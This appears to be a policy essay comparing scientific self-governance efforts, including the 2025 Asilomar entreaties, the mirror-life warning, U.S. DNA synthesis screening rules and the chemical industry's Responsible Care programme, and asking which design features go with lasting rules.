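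An entreaty that met this threshold had some support, but participants as a whole may not have agreed with it. With 300 participants, ten contradictory entreaties could all have passed even if nobody had signed more than one. The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2017 had required 90% support, and their principles were too general to enforce. A low threshold lets people be specific because they don't have to satisfy everyone, but a regulator can't tell which parts of the result the field as a whole would accept.

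Several of the entreaties are specific. The one on AI, which Cobb calls the most detailed, proposes sorting AI models into levels by risk, as laboratories sort organisms, and screening orders for made-to-order biological molecules. There was good reason to doubt voluntary precautions. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, had left human viruses out of its training data, but within a month of the model's publication a user had put such data back and shared the altered model online.

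Other entreaties condemn biological weapons or suggest how to judge the hazards of releasing an organism. Some are closer to personal reflection. In *On Trust*, Kong (2025) recalls arriving "with many aspirations, and also many uncertainties" and describes the fellowship that formed among the participants. Funders could not turn this reflection into a grant condition, and Kong presumably did not intend it as a rule.

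The organisers set a broad agenda, but Cobb found no debate about human genetic engineering or about gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population. He also found little discussion of gain-of-function research, which the organisers had raised but the participants did not take up. When the White House banned dangerous gain-of-function research in July 2026, the scientists had no joint position to offer.

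### A promise or a request

On 1 August 2026 Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt published an analysis in *Trends in Biotechnology* that sorts the 27 entreaties into six groups: regulation, governance, release, data, research and community. In the Making Science Public essay *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, Brigitte Nerlich praises them for working hard to reconcile positions that do not obviously agree and for accepting the disagreement that remains. Readers can use the analysis to find the meeting's proposals on a topic such as the release of engineered microbes, but a regulator would still have to choose among them.

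Nerlich's main argument is about the form of the texts. She draws on the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who studied how people act by speaking. A speaker who makes a promise takes on an obligation, and one who makes a request tries to get another person to act. A third kind of statement changes the situation because the speaker has the authority to make it, as when a chair declares a meeting closed.

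In Nerlich's reading, the scientists of 1975 promised not to proceed without containment, and NIH used its authority to turn that promise into guidelines. The people who signed an entreaty in 2025 asked others to act but committed themselves to nothing, so regulators have no promise to turn into a rule. She accepts that many voices may be more honest than a consensus "that might never have been there", but she thinks the meeting's format spreads responsibility so widely that nobody can hold the signatories to account.

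Her distinction explains a weakness, but it oversimplifies the events of 1975. The 1975 statement was only advice, and NIH had set up the committee that wrote its guidelines because the 1974 letter requested one. The mirror-life warning was also largely a request, and some funders have granted it.

So regulators and funders can act on a request. It helps if the scientists making it say who should do what, as they did in 1974 and 2024. It probably also helps if they are willing to follow the rule themselves. According to Cobb, the more precise requests are only implicitly addressed to funders, governments and leading scientists, which makes them easy for any one agency to ignore.

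Cobb had argued the other side in September 2025, almost a year before Nerlich wrote. He regarded the entreaties as "beginnings, not conclusions", and thought the 1975 participants had reached a decision because they had one limited aim, which they could settle by vote. Cernea Clark reports that the organisers meant from the start to leave room for dissent. Jonathan Silberg, a Rice biologist who took part, acknowledged that some people were frustrated not to get further, but called the meeting "the first leg of a relay race".

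Their defence is fair as far as honesty goes. Two entreaties on using genetic engineering in conservation set out both sides, which is more accurate than a vague compromise. But the entreaties need others to act on them, and by late 2026 no funder or regulator appeared to have turned any of the 27 texts into a rule. Campos has presented the meeting's work to audiences in China and elsewhere, which is useful publicity but does not make anyone responsible for continuing it.

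### Groups that rejected the meeting's authority

Civil-society organisations objected on more basic grounds, saying in a statement that the 2025 meeting had no authority to set policy. Before the meeting, GMWatch (2025), a campaign site critical of genetic engineering, asked what social function the gathering would serve and quoted the historian Charles Weiner's complaint that the biologists of 1975 had concentrated "on the means, not the ends". Inf'OGM (2025) adds that private companies, with their financial demands, now have a far larger role in the field than they did in 1975.

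The organisers answered part of this criticism by inviting opponents of biotechnology and giving economic and social questions their own theme. Some younger participants used that theme to propose community-owned laboratories and other alternatives to ordinary companies, but Cobb heard few if any people directly criticise the biotech industry or its focus on profit. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and inviting a varied group does not give a private meeting the right to decide for people who were not there.

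Nerlich and the civil-society groups make conflicting criticisms. She regrets that the participants produced nothing a regulator could readily turn into a rule, while the groups denied that the participants had any business setting policy. The entreaties are at least consistent with the groups' objection, because they leave the decision to somebody else. A firmer promise from the same people would hardly satisfy Nerlich, since she also complains that scientists treated the public mainly as an audience on both occasions.

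### Two years of results

Both efforts produced plenty of discussion and publications. The mirror-life warning has also led some funders to adopt part of its advice, and there is fair evidence that a few laboratories have changed their plans. The 2025 meeting has no comparable record of either, although conversations there may have influenced participants in undocumented ways.

Mirror life was also discussed at Asilomar, which allows a closer comparison. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers, more than three times the number required, joined those who wrote the warning in signing an entreaty that nobody should create mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Many participants in a large and varied meeting could apparently agree when the request was narrow and few people wanted what they were giving up. However, the effort to prevent mirror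 life also had a prior campaign, a technical report and a dedicated nonprofit, so the wording of the request alone can't explain its greater progress afterwards.

It is too soon to call the rest of the entreaties a failure. By December 2026, only 22 months had passed since the Asilomar meeting and 18 since the entreaties came out, while the British academies' advice on nanoparticles took more than a decade to affect European chemicals law.

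Nobody can yet measure whether the mirror-life warning has reduced harm, because its signatories estimated that a mirror organism was very unlikely by the end of 2026 anyway. A better early test would be what a funder decides when a well-qualified laboratory applies for money to build one.

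## Which design features go with lasting rules

Ten years is a reasonable test of whether a rule has lasted. The NIH guidelines of 1976 easily meet it. The stem cell society's guidelines meet it where a government or university enforces them, and a few of the British academies' recommendations on nanoparticles do because the European Union wrote similar duties into law. The other reviews have produced no rule that old, and some never recommended any rules.

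The table compares eight reviews from the six fields on features that organisers, critics or historians have thought important. The last column gives the furthest step each review has reached on the outcome scale, where 2 is a published text, 3 is adoption by someone with power, and 4 is changed practice. Nobody has good evidence that any of them reached step 5, reduced harm.

| Review | Specific decision to take | Narrow scope | Gatekeeper ready to adopt | Threat of outside regulation | Promise or request | Outsiders on the panel | Standing body to revise the text | Step reached |
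|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both | Hardly any | Yes | 4 |
| Stem cell guidelines, since 2006 | Yes | Fairly | In some countries | Varies by country | Mostly a request | Ethicists | Yes | 3, some signs of 4 |
| Foresight guidelines, 1999–2006 | No | Yes | No | Weak | Request | Hardly any | Until 2006 | 2 |
| British academies on nanotechnology, 2004 | Several | No | Partly | Some | Request | Yes | No | 3, years later |
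| Collider safety reviews, 1999–2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes, the laboratory | Weak | Neither | No | No | 2 |
| AAAI panel, 2008–09 | No | No | No | Weak | Request | Few | No | 2 |
| Mirror-life warning, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Some funders | Weak | Mostly a request | Few | A nonprofit | 3, early signs of 4 |
| Asilomar meeting, 2025 | No | No | No | Weak | Request | Many | No | 2 |

Some of these entries are debatable. The collider reviewers' low number is not a failure if they were right that nothing needed restricting.

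### Decisions, scope and participants

The biologists of 1975 needed an agreement to end a pause on some of their own experiments, so even those who disliked the draft had a reason to vote for it. But a specific decision doesn't always produce a lasting rule. The collider reviewers also had a specific question, whether a particular machine was safe to run, and their answer covered only that machine. Brookhaven later upgraded its collider without a new assessment.

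The mirror-life warning is the best support for a narrow scope, because it has made far more progress with funders than the rest of the Asilomar entreaties. The British academies' advice is harder to reconcile with this, since their government had asked about nanotechnology as a whole and parts of the advice still became law. The academies had told particular bodies what to do, which suggests that a broad scope does less harm than vague advice. Foresight's rule against self-copying machines was narrow, but no funder adopted it.

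Outsiders seem to make little difference to whether a rule lasts. The 1975 meeting had hardly any and led to rules that have lasted half a century, while the 2025 meeting had many and has led to no rules. The best evidence that outsiders do matter is the Cambridge review board, a group of residents whose advice the city council turned into an ordinance. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, describe the scientists' meeting at Asilomar as a small part of a much larger process. They point out that people in Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other cities also worked out local rules instead of simply accepting the scientists' recommendations. They conclude from this and two other histories that self-policing by experts is never enough to earn public trust. Three histories are weak evidence for "never", but the claim is mainly about legitimacy, so someone could accept it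 and still doubt that outsiders make rules last longer.

Aidinoff and Kaiser also want experts and officials to reassess a technology at regular intervals. The stem cell society has done this for twenty years, and its guidelines would probably be useless by now if it had not. Regular revision can keep an adopted rule from going out of date, but it doesn't always produce one. AI100 has a standing committee and a century of planned reports but has produced no rules.

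The threat of outside regulation clearly influenced the biologists, who wrote a more definite text after an evening with lawyers. But some funders have turned against mirror life with hardly any threat of legislation, so such a threat can't be essential. A review also doesn't need a promise from the scientists, since NIH and the mirror-life funders both acted on requests.

### Customers who can go elsewhere

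Of the design features in the table, having a gatekeeper best matches the outcomes. Every review that reached step 3 had at least one funder, government or institution prepared to act on it, and NIH is the strongest example. The best counterexample is NeurIPS, the AI conference, which could reject any paper but still dropped its compulsory section on harm after one year. This suggests that a gatekeeper also has to care enough about a rule to keep checking that people follow it.

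Stephen Maurer, whose history of self-governance in science covers the wartime embargo on fission papers, argues in *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2014) that private rules seem to work only when big customers buy from suppliers with high fixed costs and thin profit margins. A simple calculation shows that the customers don't have to be unanimous.

Suppose an industry receives 100,000 orders a year. Each supplier has fixed costs of $2 million and earns $100 on an order after paying for materials, so it needs 20,000 orders to break even. If customers who insist on a safety standard place a share $s$ of all orders, a supplier that ignores the standard can compete only for the rest. It goes out of business if

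$$(1-s) \times 100{,}000 < 20{,}000,$$

which is true once $s$ is above 80%. The other customers may not care about safety, but they end up buying from firms that meet the standard anyway. If the supplier earns only $50 an order, it needs 40,000 orders, and the threshold falls to 60%.

In Maurer's most striking example, newspapers reported that tuna fishermen were killing dolphins, and three canning companies with 84% of American sales stopped buying tuna caught that way. Dolphin deaths worldwide fell by 97%, although American diplomacy and legislation also helped.

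A university laboratory has salaries and equipment to pay for and no profits to fall back on, and it often depends on one or two funders. NIH could therefore change how American biologists worked without first persuading every other funder. A company with private investors and millions of customers is much harder to influence, because it can lose almost any one of them and carry on.

Maurer considers Asilomar "a limited kind of self-governance" because the biologists were petitioning a government. He is interested in the case because they managed to suppress certain experiments until the government could act. By his standard, the purest cases of self-governance come from industry, which has also left better records of whether anyone complied.

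### Two attempts in synthetic biology

Academics and companies in synthetic biology tried to deal with the same danger within a few years of each other, so their efforts are more comparable than most rows in the table. Companies have sold DNA made to order since 1999. By 2005 scientists had used synthetic DNA to recreate two human viruses, and people began to worry about what a criminal might order.

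In May 2006 more than 300 people met in Berkeley for the field's second international conference. The organisers planned to use the last day to act on biosecurity. In *Biosecurity and Biosafety*, Keasling and Endy wrote that most ideas for improving biosecurity would need new laws or treaties, but that the field could carry out some of them itself. They wrote that the meeting would be a chance to "debate, vote and launch community initiatives". Maurer and two colleagues had written a paper setting out options. OpenWetWare's *Biosecurity resolutions* (2006) includes comments on that paper from an open discussion at MIT in April.

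In Sciences Citoyennes' *An Open Letter from Social Movements and other Civil Society Organizations* (2006), a coalition of 38 outside organisations objected to the vote and called for public debate and regulation. According to a press report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the participants then decided not to adopt Maurer's proposed code of conduct.

The drafters settled for a declaration that bound nobody. The revised draft, OpenWetWare's *Declaration of the Second International Meeting on Synthetic Biology* (2006), has four resolutions. Two support further discussion, one supports a working group to improve the software that checks DNA orders, and one supports checks by every company. The drafters cited a survey in which only five of twelve companies systematically checked their orders. They also encouraged buyers to avoid companies that did not check. This was a sensible idea, very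 close to Maurer's theory, but they did not get any large buyer to agree to it.

The companies went further, according to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology. Several were already screening orders by comparing each sequence with those of known germs and passing close matches to an expert. In July 2009, for example, a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30% of the genome of a newly discovered fever virus from Blue Heron, an American supplier. Staff investigated the order, concluded that it was legitimate and filled it. This kind of review is expensive. A biologist with a doctorate might spend two hours on an order, and the industry's average order cost about $10,000.

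In 2009 the two largest suppliers proposed replacing the experts with an automatic check against a fixed list. Others in the industry objected that this would catch less than existing methods, and the two firms backed down. That November a group led by German companies completed a code of conduct that kept the experts. AstraZeneca, one of the industry's biggest customers, had sent an observer to the group's discussions. It clearly wanted its suppliers to regulate themselves but avoided saying how strictly.

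According to Lok, in *Gene-makers put forward security standards*, few companies were willing to sign the German group's code at first. Two weeks later, five firms with more than 80% of the world market announced their own protocol, which differed only in minor details. The German group had drafted its code openly, while the five firms had written theirs in secret. Openness evidently had little effect on the content, but the large firms' protocol covered more of the market.

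Customer pressure probably explains part of this, but no one has measured how much. A Shanghai supplier adopted the German code almost at once, presumably to keep its Western business, and AstraZeneca's presence must have made companies take the issue more seriously. But the companies also feared regulation and knew that one disaster could ruin them all.

The US government's next step is the best evidence that a threat of regulation can discourage stricter industry standards. A federal advisory board had recommended in 2006 that the government make screening compulsory. Instead, in late November 2009, days after the companies' protocols came out, officials published draft guidance that was voluntary and less strict than those protocols. Some executives then argued that further private standards were unnecessary because their firms were already ahead of the government. Industry talks about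 stricter standards largely stopped.

### From a request to a condition of funding

The government finished its guidance in 2010. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the industry updated its own standards in 2017, and the government revised its guidance in 2023 but kept it voluntary. In April 2024 the White House published ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, under which researchers with federal life-science grants would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 a new president ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether a replacement existed.

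That June, scientists, national security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The replacement came on 5 November 2026. It requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen their orders. 王 (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the government will phase in these requirements over 340 days, so they should be fully in force by October 2027. Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to checked screening real progress, but doubted that the federal standards agency responsible would get enough money for the work.

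The U.S. DNA screening policy covers only people who take federal money, which leaves the same gap that NIH left in 1976. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close it. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would do so by requiring every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen its orders, with audits and test orders to catch companies that don't.

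Even without a law, federal grantees may be a large enough group of customers to change the whole industry. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who signed the mirror-life warning, hopes that suppliers will decide to screen all customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) applies the same reasoning to other countries, where suppliers that want American business may adopt American rules without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts.

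The academics in Berkeley asked for universal screening in 2006, and a binding American rule for part of the market will take full effect 21 years later. NIH issued its rules sixteen months after Asilomar. Both sets of rules rest on the power to withhold grants, so the difference in timing shows how much depends on whether a funder wants to use that power.

### A programme with almost everything except penalties

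Chemical manufacturers provide a much larger test. In 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, the American industry's trade association created Responsible Care. As a condition of membership, companies had to join the programme and promise to follow its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The association had a staff, held regular meetings and faced a real threat of regulation. As designed, the programme had most of the features in the table.

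The association's approach did not include penalties, and a board member described it as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), examined whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions that factories had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members in any year after the programme began.

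A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each by its toxicity. They took the weights from the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. The threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of the former counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of product:

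$$\text{relative emissions} = \text{actual emissions} - \text{predicted emissions}.$$

A facility with a positive score was dirtier than others like it. The companies that joined were already dirtier than their competitors by this measure when they joined, perhaps because they had more to gain from looking responsible.

In King and Lenox's main model, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter model that compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme worsened members' performance, but they found no sign that it helped. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction that Responsible Care did not cause.

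In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought this evidence was weaker than it looked. Few companies joined or left during the study, which left little data for the stricter model. In the main model, members might have improved slowly because they already had stubborn pollution problems when they joined, not because of the programme.

They dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant under study. For example, a company might join because its plant in New Jersey is under local pressure. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, so comparing it with similar plants outside the programme is fairer. Using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they again found no reduction. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7–9% relative to similar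 plants, which would cancel more than a year of the industry's average progress.

Two studies with different methods found that Responsible Care did not cut its members' pollution. Both cover only the years before outside certification began in 2002, so they don't show whether certification helped. King and Lenox contrast the programme with a self-policing body in the American nuclear power industry, which twice passed its findings about a plant to the government regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from informed outsiders. If so, outsiders are more useful for enforcing rules than for drafting them, which would fit their poor results in the table.

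These results are discouraging for anyone who expects a published code, a membership society and regular meetings to change behaviour by themselves. But they come from chemical companies, not laboratories, and reputation may restrain scientists more than it restrains companies.

### Could circumstances explain everything?

*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021), a summer research project by Jia Yuan Loke, compares past attempts by private groups to control dangerous technology. Loke looked for parallels with AI development, collecting 20 candidates from internet searches, books and colleagues and spending an hour or two on each. Loke scored the candidates 5, 3 or 1 on whether private actors had led the attempt, whether the problem affected third parties and whether it concerned a technology. Loke ended up with six cases: the fission embargo,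 Asilomar, biology journals' attempts to restrict dangerous papers, synthetic biology, DNA suppliers and nanotechnology.

Five factors seemed to make such efforts more likely:

- People can see the danger.
- The government looks ready to step in.
- The field is small.
- Gatekeepers support the effort.
- Well-known scientists support it.

The embargo and Asilomar were the most successful of the six cases and had nearly all of these factors, although the physicists acted without any threat from the government. Loke acknowledged that there were few cases, that many came from biology, and that there was no reliable way to tell which factor mattered most. Loke also asked what makes self-governance more likely to occur, but it occurred in all six cases, so answering that question requires a comparison with fields in which nobody tried. Because Loke relied heavily on Maurer's book, the two don't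 count as independent evidence.

Even if the embargo on fission papers slowed Germany's bomb, it may also have hastened the Soviet one. Aidinoff and Kaiser report that the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed that American papers on fission were dwindling, took this as confirmation of his suspicions, and pressed his government harder to take the subject seriously.

An organiser can choose little of what is on Loke's list. Nobody planning a review can make the field smaller or the danger more visible. A sceptic could explain every row of the table by circumstances like these, without mentioning design. In 1975 the worrying experiments were already within reach, the important laboratories were few enough for their scientists to meet in one conference centre, and most of the American ones depended on NIH. The AAAI panel and Foresight, by contrast, were considering machines that did not exist,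 so they had no experiments to list and could not have produced anything like the biologists' list of experiments and precautions.

The size of the field matters most when one breach is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose each laboratory has a 99.9% chance of respecting a pause. With 100 laboratories, the chance that all of them do is

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

With 5,000 equally conscientious laboratories it is $0.999^{5000}$, or less than 1%.

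On this view, a review's design mostly reflects its circumstances. A visible danger in a small field gives scientists a specific question, a short list of people to persuade and an agency that is already worried. People who copy the design without those circumstances should fail, and two groups more or less did. Foresight modelled its guidelines on the NIH's, and the Berkeley proposal reminded some people of Asilomar, but neither group had a funder waiting to act.

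Mirror life is harder for the sceptic to explain, because funders have acted even though many estimates put the danger decades away. The sceptic can reply that the rule was easy to accept because hardly anyone wanted to build a mirror organism. That's plausible, but it adds a condition to save the theory, and a sceptic who keeps adding conditions can explain any result.

Cases where the design changed but the circumstances changed little are more informative. American nanotube makers cooperated far more once the Environmental Protection Agency required safety tests than when it had only asked for them, although the nanotubes had not become more dangerous. In synthetic biology, an appeal went out to all buyers in 2006. Three years later, firms that controlled most of the market issued protocols, which spread much faster.

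The scientists of 1974 also changed their own circumstances by asking for an NIH committee in their letter, so NIH had one ready in 1975. Organisers can't create a rich funder, but they can identify one that might adopt a rule and involve it before anyone drafts the text.

The evidence that enforcement matters is fairly good, because it holds up in these comparisons and the chemical industry data also support it. The sceptic's explanation of why narrow scope, a promise or a particular mix of participants goes with lasting rules is still about as convincing as the organisers'.

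### The reviews nobody remembers

Six fields are very few for testing seven features. Imagine that each feature is a coin toss with no connection to the result. The chance that one of them matches the outcomes in at least five of the six fields is 7 in 64, or about 11%. With seven such features, the chance that at least one does this well is

$$1 - \left(\frac{57}{64}\right)^7 \approx 0.56.$$

So even if none of these features affected success, at least one would more likely than not appear to. The actual chance is higher, because the people who proposed the features already knew how the famous cases had turned out.

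Fame makes the problem worse by making narrow reviews look more successful than broad ones, even when scope makes no difference. Suppose scientists carry out 200 reviews, half narrow and half broad, and 10% of each kind lead to lasting rules. Historians remember all 20 successes but forget most of the failures. A broad review about robots or the end of the world is more entertaining than a narrow one about ventilation, so they remember ten broad failures and only one narrow one. Among the reviews they remember, 10 of the 11 narrow ones succeeded, compared with 10 of the 20 broad ones.

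| | Remembered successes | Remembered failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reviews | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Broad reviews | 10 | 10 | 50% |

In this invented example, anyone who studies only the remembered cases will wrongly conclude that narrow reviews work much better and that about two-thirds of reviews succeed. The list of real cases looks similarly skewed. Its failures include reviews of grey goo and an intelligence explosion, subjects people would remember whatever the reviewers had done. It would be very hard to find a committee that wrote careful advice on a dull hazard and saw every funder ignore it.

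The list also leaves out lasting rules that didn't start with a self-review. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe one set from the same years as Asilomar. In 1974, after revelations about abuses such as the Tuskegee study of syphilis in Black men, Congress required local boards to review federally funded research on people. Each board has to include someone who represents nonscientific concerns. These boards still decide which studies can go ahead, so the rules have lasted as long as the NIH guidelines.

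A fairer sample would start with a complete list, such as every report on research hazards that national academies and large scientific societies published in a given decade. One group of researchers would record each report's design without knowing its outcome, and another would check whether any funder, journal or government had acted on it within ten years. King and Lenox could do something similar for chemical companies only because the law required members and non-members to report their emissions on the same form, whether or not they polluted.
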